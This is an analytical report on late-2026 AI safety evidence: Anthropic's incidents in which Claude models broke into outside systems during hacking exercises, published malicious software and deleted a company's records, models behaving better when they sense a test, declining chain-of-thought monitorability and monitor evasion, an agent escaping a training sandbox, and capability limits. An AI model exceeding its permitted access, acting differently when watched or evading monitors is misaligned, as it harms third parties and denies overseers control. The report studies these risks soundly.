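Anthropic describes four incidents in its own testing in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In one incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that was installed on 15 real systems. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records.

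The same assessment contains good evidence that filters help when they are on. In Anthropic's tests, the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had examined in depth. New monitors that can stop a model while it is working also caught the behaviour reliably. But one set of monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic's audits before release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe.

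Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. It later found the fourth, then searched 481 million records of many kinds without finding another case as severe. The rate of four incidents in 481 million records does not measure the risk in ordinary use. Only 9.2 million of the records showed enough sign of internet access to justify a closer look, and in many of the rest a model probably had no way to reach an outside system. Anthropic has since given METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

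### Whether newer models behave better

In AISI's replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. When Anthropic simulated its own Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

It is unclear how much of this improvement would carry over to the real world. The newer models in AISI's replays also indicated more often that they were being tested, and a model might behave well mainly when it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the change. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation, since adding more exercises in good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning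 it had seen in Mythos 5.

Awareness of a test could also make models look more dangerous than they are. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back if they had believed the victim was real. Neither the 30% figure nor the fall from 80% can therefore be converted into a rate of real attacks. Even so, training that fails three times in ten in a situation like this needs to be backed by other safeguards.

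In its own tests, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. But Gooding describes independent tests in which Astra still exceeded its permitted scope. Astra may well be an improvement on Sol, but the independent tests are a reason not to rely on OpenAI's results alone.

### AISI's hardest simulated network

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both Astra models had compromised it without human help in every completed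 run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. In response, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

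The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security team tried to stop the intruder and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the first Astra model, also found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The evaluations used different targets, so they do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that Astra can defeat many ordinary defences, but the best may still hold.

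Greater hacking ability also helps defenders. According to the security company MindFort, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws before its release, and OpenAI reported them to the maintainers. Such reports make software safer if maintainers fix the flaws before attackers find them, but many maintainers are volunteers, which may limit how quickly they can respond.

### What a test with safeguards off can show

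AISI had switched off the Astra models' safeguards against hacking, and it states that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. A member of the public who wanted to use Astra for an attack would first have to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring that OpenAI has added. The chance that such a person succeeds is roughly

chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model then completes the attack.

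The Zero Energy test measured only the second factor. Suppose safeguards stop 99 out of 100 would-be attackers. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which never compromised the network, the chance of success against a similar target would be close to zero with or without safeguards. With Astra, which always compromised it, the chance would be about 1%, and only because of the safeguards. The test therefore shows how much OpenAI now depends on its safeguards, but not that the released product is dangerous.

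These safeguards are sometimes absent. A thief who stole a model could run it without the company's filters, and the company's own researchers sometimes use unfiltered versions. The Hugging Face attack, the July incident and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during testing, outside the protections of a released product. Critics are right that those protections benefit ordinary users, but the usual warning about misaligned AI also covers what happens inside a laboratory before release, where protection can be much weaker.

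Switching off filters does not remove a model's training, so these tests can reveal misalignment if the model does something nobody asked for, as Mythos 5 did in July. Zero Energy is different because AISI told the models to attack the network. Their success is evidence of what a criminal or a misaligned model could do with the same ability, but it is not evidence that Astra would attack anyone without being told to.

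Testers also need time to find such problems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, while computing costs were rising and the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure. A short test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than a long one that finds none.

### Models that are harder to monitor

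Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering or acting. If a monitor finds a harmful plan there, it can block the action. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into checking models before release, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A readable chain of thought can help with all three.

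*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the same trend for general readers. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what that reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When AISI told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes (isolated computer environments), recent models also evaded one kind of monitor more often. AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

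In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models which predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers describe these two abilities as imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

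This weakens the argument that safeguards will improve along with AI, because some of the training that makes a model more capable also makes one of its safeguards less reliable. Monitoring can still work, though. Anthropic's newest live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents, and monitors can also examine a model's actions.

According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and monitors catch 90% of those cases, so one goes undetected. Its successor misbehaves in only five, but monitors catch 70%, so an average of 1.5 go undetected. Users of the better-behaved model therefore face more undetected failures. Critics of doom scenarios need detection rates as well as misbehaviour rates to support their case, and nobody has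 published both for ordinary use.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filters and monitoring work only while a company controls access to its model. Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, publishes the parameters (weights) of its Kimi models, so anyone with enough computing power can run them independently. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, points out that Moonshot's own filters do not protect against misuse of such a copy.

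The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint British and American evaluation of a model Moonshot released in July 2026. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking tasks, but that the model was far less capable at them than the leading American models.

For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability itself. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported for Reuters on 24 October that Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning while trying to preserve its general programming skill. Moonshot then ran a hacking test on versions with and without the change. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the predecessor's score for comparison.

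| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro without the safeguard | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro with the safeguard | 81% |

Without the safeguard, the score would have risen by 57.5 points in one generation. The safeguard removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Percentages understate changes near the top of a scale because there is little room left to improve. The safeguard looks stronger when the odds of success are compared on a logarithmic scale, but it still removes only about 27% of the gain.

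Moonshot released the two models about 100 days apart. If hacking ability grew steadily over that period, the safeguard delayed it by two to four weeks. Steady growth is a crude assumption, but a much more realistic one would probably not lengthen the delay to years.

A safeguard that removes a fixed amount of a dangerous ability from each generation of models lowers the level of that ability but does not slow its growth. If each generation adds 50 points on some open-ended scale and the safeguard always removes 10, each released model still scores 50 points higher than the last. To hold the ability where it started, developers would have to remove 50 points from the first new model, 100 from the second and 150 from the third. A critic who relies on such safeguards has to explain why they will improve as quickly as the models do.

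According to OpenAI's figures, the share of forbidden requests that got through fell by about four-fifths between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which shows that some safeguards can improve quickly. But refusals are harder to get around when the company can also monitor accounts and update its filters. Outsiders can retrain a model whose weights are public, and might restore some of what Moonshot removed.

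InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of hacking capability, a narrower aim than making the model harmless. By that standard, the 33% score matters less than what attackers can already do with other tools. If a stronger model is freely available, K3.1 Pro adds little danger even at 81%. But a stronger American model behind filters is not an equal substitute, because an attacker may prefer a weaker model that never refuses.

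The scores also come from Moonshot's own test. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, credits the company with an unusually frank account but notes that nobody outside it could check the figures when it published them. Moonshot did at least compare versions with and without the safeguard, a comparison missing from many announcements of new safeguards.

### Limits on capability

If safeguards can fall behind a model's abilities, developers could limit those abilities until the safeguards catch up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin's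 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

They suggest using perplexity as the yardstick, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model gives that word a higher probability, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers also use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

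The choice has some logic, because Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. One reason monitoring is becoming harder is that models can reason without writing it down, and Pachocki and colleagues had found that models with lower perplexity can do more of this.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's figures for loss and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that, as the basis for a limit, loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy for companies to game, and would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

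The Kimi models illustrate the first drawback. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro has the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures the base model, so it would have been about the same for both. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have missed the rise in the hacking score from 33% to 81%, which occurred even with the safeguard.

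Kaplan's third drawback could also defeat part of the limit's purpose. If companies responded to the limit with more reinforcement learning, their models might gain more control over what their reasoning shows, as Pachocki and colleagues found. The limit would then slow one trend that makes models hard to monitor but encourage another. Pachocki's proposal allows measurements besides loss, so companies could add tests of hacking, research ability and monitorability.

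Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. Until somebody settles those points, the proposal is a statement of intent that a company under commercial pressure could interpret loosely. There is some evidence that OpenAI would stop. By its own account, an agent broke out of a training sandbox, and in September the company temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models in response, "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman want shared rules because a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors.
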